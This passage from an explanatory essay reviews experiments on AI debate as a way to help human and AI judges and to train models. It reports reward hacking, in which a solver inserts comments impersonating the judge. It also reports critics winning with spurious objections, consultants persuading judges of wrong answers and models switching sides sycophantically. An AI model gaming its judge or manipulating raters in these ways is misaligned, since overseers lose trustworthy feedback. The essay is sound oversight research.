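Debate's overall advantage was statistically significant, but its advantage among skeptics alone was not. Mainstream judges did worse after consultancy largely because consultants talked them out of correct answers. When a mainstream judge started with the right answer and the consultant argued for the wrong one, the judge switched about 60% of the time.

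The session counts help explain why debate might provide a better training signal. Judges ended up agreeing with consultants about 84% of the time when the consultants argued for the truth and about 63% of the time when they argued for a falsehood. A model trained on those verdicts would be rewarded only 21 percentage points more often for arguing for the truth. In the debates, the true side won 70% of the time and the false side 30%, a gap of 40 points.

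For someone who just wants advice, consultancy looks worse here than an ordinary assistant would, because most assistants are right more than half the time. If a consultant were right with probability s and the judges responded to it as they did in the experiment, their accuracy would be

0.84s + 0.37(1 − s)

This matches debate's 70% when s is about 0.7. A person whose assistant is more reliable than that might do better by listening only to it, at least on claims like these.

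Debate also improved the judges' calibration. Their Brier score, where lower is better, fell from 0.272 to 0.231 after debate but rose from 0.266 to 0.335 after consultancy. Answering every question with 50% confidence would score 0.25, so the judges did worse than that before the debates and only slightly better afterward. They were still overconfident, especially when they reported more than 80% confidence.

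The comparison has a serious weakness. Everyone did consultancy first, and the researchers then chose 51 of the 68 for the debates, favoring those who had engaged thoughtfully and explained their reasoning well. These people may have learned more from debate because they were more careful or had more practice. They began the debates only slightly more accurate than the full group had been before consultancy, so they probably didn't know much more about COVID-19. Rahman and colleagues also tested claims about climate change, but only with AI judges.

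### A test on unfamiliar topics

Carro and colleagues avoided this problem by having each person judge only one case. They recruited 507 people for five versions of the experiment, including debate, consultancy and group discussion. The questions covered ten scientific and technological topics that few people know well, such as mirror life. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the arguments.

Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after debate, a statistically significant gain. After consultancy, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, which is consistent with no change, but people became more confident.

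The gain from debate is less impressive than it looks, because people in the main debate condition started below the 50% that guessing would give. Guessing at random after reading the debate would have raised their accuracy by almost nine points. The final 57.6% also isn't clearly better than chance. The percentages imply that only about 92 of the 507 people were in this condition, so the margin of error is about ten points either way.

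Pooling judgments seemed to help. When the researchers combined several people's verdicts, weighting confident ones more heavily, accuracy rose from 45.8% before debate to 65.3% after it. Having people discuss the debate with one another did not raise accuracy further. Individual confidence was also a somewhat useful guide to accuracy. Across the debate and discussion groups, people were right 61.3% of the time overall and 74.0% of the time when their confidence was at least 75 out of 100.

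AI judges had mixed results. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4% after debate, but the accuracy of Gemma 3 4B, a small open model from Google, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. Claude Sonnet 4 also seemed to get worse, though the drop wasn't statistically significant. The researchers suggest that debate helps most when it supplies information that the judge lacks. The larger AI judges probably knew many of the facts already, so they had little to gain.

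Companies would presumably rely heavily on AI judges, because hiring people to read millions of debates would cost too much. Groups of AI judges didn't clearly solve the problem. When three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 discussed a debate, an outvoted copy gave up a right answer 25.8% of the time, but switched from a wrong answer to the right one only 17.7% of the time. In groups of different models, outvoted judges changed their answers more often when they were wrong than when they were right.

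Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal report in *When does debate help a weak judge?* that debate improved judgments of code and logic problems only when the judge was above a capability threshold. In a later version of the paper, most of the gains came from judges rejecting wrong answers. A rater needs the same kind of help to reject a fluent but baseless reassurance, but wrong code contains errors that a critic can point to, and such a reassurance may not.

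### Training a model against a critic

Those experiments used debate to help a judge, without training the debaters. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind tested debate as a training method in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. "Reward hacking" means earning high rewards by exploiting the judge's errors, and "RLAIF" is reinforcement learning from AI feedback.

The researchers trained one model to play two roles on competition-style math problems. As the solver it wrote a solution, and as the critic it argued that the solution was wrong. A weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, read both and voted eight times on whether the final answer was correct. The rewards were

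solver's reward = r

critic's reward = 1 − r

where r is the share of votes for the solver. If six of the eight votes went to the solver, it earned 0.75 and the critic 0.25, apart from penalties for breaking the rules on format and length. The researchers used the true answers only to measure progress. For comparison, they trained a solver with the same judge but no critic, and another with rewards based on the true answers.

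| Training | Peak accuracy |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge and critic | 74.7% |
| True answers | 77.3% |

Debate therefore closed about 45% of the gap between training with the judge alone and training with true answers. The results after the peak are probably more important. Without a critic, the solver's reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. It learned to insert comments that impersonated the judge or an opponent, and 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained them. The judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500. With a critic, the judge stayed reliable for much longer and the solver's accuracy held near its peak.

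A developer training a model on restaurant advice could not tell when accuracy had peaked, because there would be no true answers to check against, so a method whose accuracy stays near its peak would be especially valuable. However, the debate runs used a quarter of the learning rate and devoted only half of each batch to the solver, so slower training may account for some of the delay in reward hacking.

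Kenton and colleagues also tried a method closer to ordinary preference comparisons. They showed the judge two solutions to the same problem, without a critic, and rewarded the one the judge preferred. The solver learned to exploit the judge even faster than when the judge saw one solution at a time, so the second solution did not substitute for a critic in this test.

### When the critic fools the judge

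The critic can exploit the judge too. In early runs without a word limit, it wrote longer and longer critiques and won on almost every problem. The researchers had to limit critiques to between 50 and 150 words to keep the game balanced, but the limit also left less room to explain a subtle error. They think a debater will learn to exploit the judge unless developers restrict it.

Telling the critic to be honest didn't help. One version of its instructions told it to confirm correct solutions and raise only serious flaws. It often conceded early in training but rarely did by the end, because conceding earned it no reward. In a separate experiment, the researchers rewarded the critic for leading the judge to the correct verdict, and it improved only slowly. It learned to classify solutions as right or wrong reasonably well when they trained it to do so, so it could often recognize a correct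 answer but had trouble convincing the judge.

Brown-Cohen and Kenton, in a post also titled *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, argue that a dishonest critic is acceptable in principle. They compare it to a defense attorney who makes the strongest possible case whether or not the client is guilty. After training, the developer discards the critic and keeps only the solver's first answer, so the critic matters only for its effect on that answer. Even so, they had hoped for better than the critic's bold text, capital letters and talk of catastrophic flaws.

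Wells and colleagues (2026) got a less favorable result. They also trained debaters on math problems with a weaker AI judge, and the solver became more accurate. But the critic learned to win with spurious objections, and exploitation of the judge got worse during training. According to Kenton and colleagues, one key difference is that the model in that study could already solve most of its problems before training. Their own study also used more capable models and harder problems. Debate's benefits may depend on the setup, but it isn't clear which of these differences, if any, explains the conflicting results.

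Wen and colleagues found that training without an opponent made wrong answers harder for people to catch in a few minutes. A critic could help those people by pointing to the error, or mislead them further by inventing one. When a model gives advice, a critic that always objects might make it too cautious. For example, if the critic wins by listing every way a restaurant can fail, the model may learn to discourage sound plans to open one as well as reckless ones.

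### Questions of value

None of these experiments covered questions without a right answer, such as how much money it is right to risk for a friend. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) studied such questions in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*. They collected 300 moral dilemmas and questions of opinion, then dropped every question that any of four models answered differently after it was reworded. That left 145 questions on which each model had a fairly stable view.

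Before each debate, the model read a description of the judge and chose which side to defend. The description was written so that the judge would probably disagree with the model. For example, a model that put duty ahead of revenge might be told it would face a vindictive judge. The models often switched to the side that suited the judge, but they rarely switched without a description. This looks like sycophancy used as a strategy for winning. However, the models weren't advising anyone, and persuading the judge was part of their task.

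Letting each debater choose its side could therefore deprive the judge of the opposing case that debate is supposed to provide when the question is about values. An investor who is judging the debate and writes "loyalty matters more to me than money" tells the debaters what the judge values, so both copies of the model might prefer to argue for investing. Assigning the sides prevents this, but may force a model to defend a weak position.

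The models were more persuasive when they defended their original views. Carro and colleagues take this as support for the assumption that lying is harder than refuting a lie. Another plausible explanation is that the judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku, shared many of the debaters' views. Across repeated debates on the same question, it chose the same side about 85% of the time, no matter which models were arguing. Carro and colleagues also suggest that the judge's prior beliefs played a substantial role. When a different AI judge compared individual arguments without knowing the models' views, it rated the arguments that went against those views as clearer and more relevant.

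Speaking order also influenced the judge, apart from the arguments. When the debaters took turns, the second speaker won significantly more often than chance in all but one of the matchups.

A judge's accuracy is the share of its verdicts that match the right answers, so nobody can calculate it for questions whose answers cannot be checked. Brier scores and measures of a judge's reliability also require known answers. For tasks that cannot be scored automatically, Brown-Cohen and Kenton suggest using a more powerful AI judge's verdicts in place of known answers. That might work for long research reports, where a better judge could find more errors. But on a question of values, a more powerful judge might have different values, or the same biases and better arguments for them.

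Researchers could measure other things instead:

- Considerations raised. Before a debate, the investor could list everything that bears on the decision. Afterward, researchers could count what they had added, such as whether the money is a loan or a share, and ask independent advisers whether those points matter.
- Understanding of the other side. The investor could explain the best argument against their choice, and someone who holds that view could judge whether they had got it right.
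- Stability of judgment. Researchers could reverse the order of the speakers, swap the debaters or ask again a week later, and see whether the verdict changes.

Each of these tests can mislead. Counting considerations rewards a long list, even one that puts the risk to the savings fourteenth. Stable judgments may reflect fixed opinions, as they perhaps did for the AI judge that picked the same side 85% of the time. But a verdict that flips when the speakers change places is almost certainly a poor basis for a decision, and researchers can detect the flip without knowing the right answer.

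### From checkable answers to hard decisions

Debate's successes on checkable questions probably carry over best when raters mainly lack expertise or time. An opponent can point a rater to a bad clause in a lease or an error in a budget, much as the critic pointed out skipped steps in a proof. The rater still has to recognize the problem, but that takes less skill than finding it.

These results apply less well when the debaters know no more than the judge. In the COVID-19 experiment, the models had sources directly relevant to each claim. Two models arguing about the restaurant would have only the investor's message, not the lease. The side arguing against investing could still point out that nobody has read the lease, so debate might show that information is missing even when it can't supply it. Simulated outcomes are an alternative for questions about the future, provided the simulation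 is realistic.

There is little evidence so far that debate would help with contested values. Kenton and colleagues warn that without an objective truth to check against, AI judges may find it much harder to tell sound arguments from persuasive or sycophantic ones. Debate could still make the conflict between values clearer to the investor, who could then decide between them.

If a developer uses debate only in training, as Brown-Cohen and Kenton plan, the investor would see a single reply from a model trained to withstand criticism, rather than the debate itself. That training might lead the model to state uncertainties early, before a critic could exploit them, or to hide them, because any admission gives the critic something to attack. The math experiments can't show which would happen, because every problem had one definite answer.

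An investor who read the whole debate would at least see a serious case on both sides, which discourages a premature decision. However, among mainstream judges who were wrong about a COVID-19 claim both before and after a session, confidence in the wrong answer still rose by about 10 points after debate, compared with 20 after consultancy, where they heard from a single adviser. Giving both sides equal space can also create doubt where little is justified, for instance about the danger of putting three quarters of one's savings into one small business.

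Picking a winner discards information about uncertainty. If every judge thinks the restaurant has a 60% chance of surviving, they will all vote that it will survive, and the winning side will earn the same reward as if they had put the chance at 99%. Asking judges for a probability would preserve the difference, though each side would still gain by pushing the number in its own direction. Debates could also allow draws, but in Kenton and colleagues' preliminary experiments, this did no better than training without a critic.

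The choice of positions can also force a decision too early. If the only positions are to invest the $60,000 or keep it, neither side is assigned to argue that the investor should read the lease first. A developer could add that as a third position.
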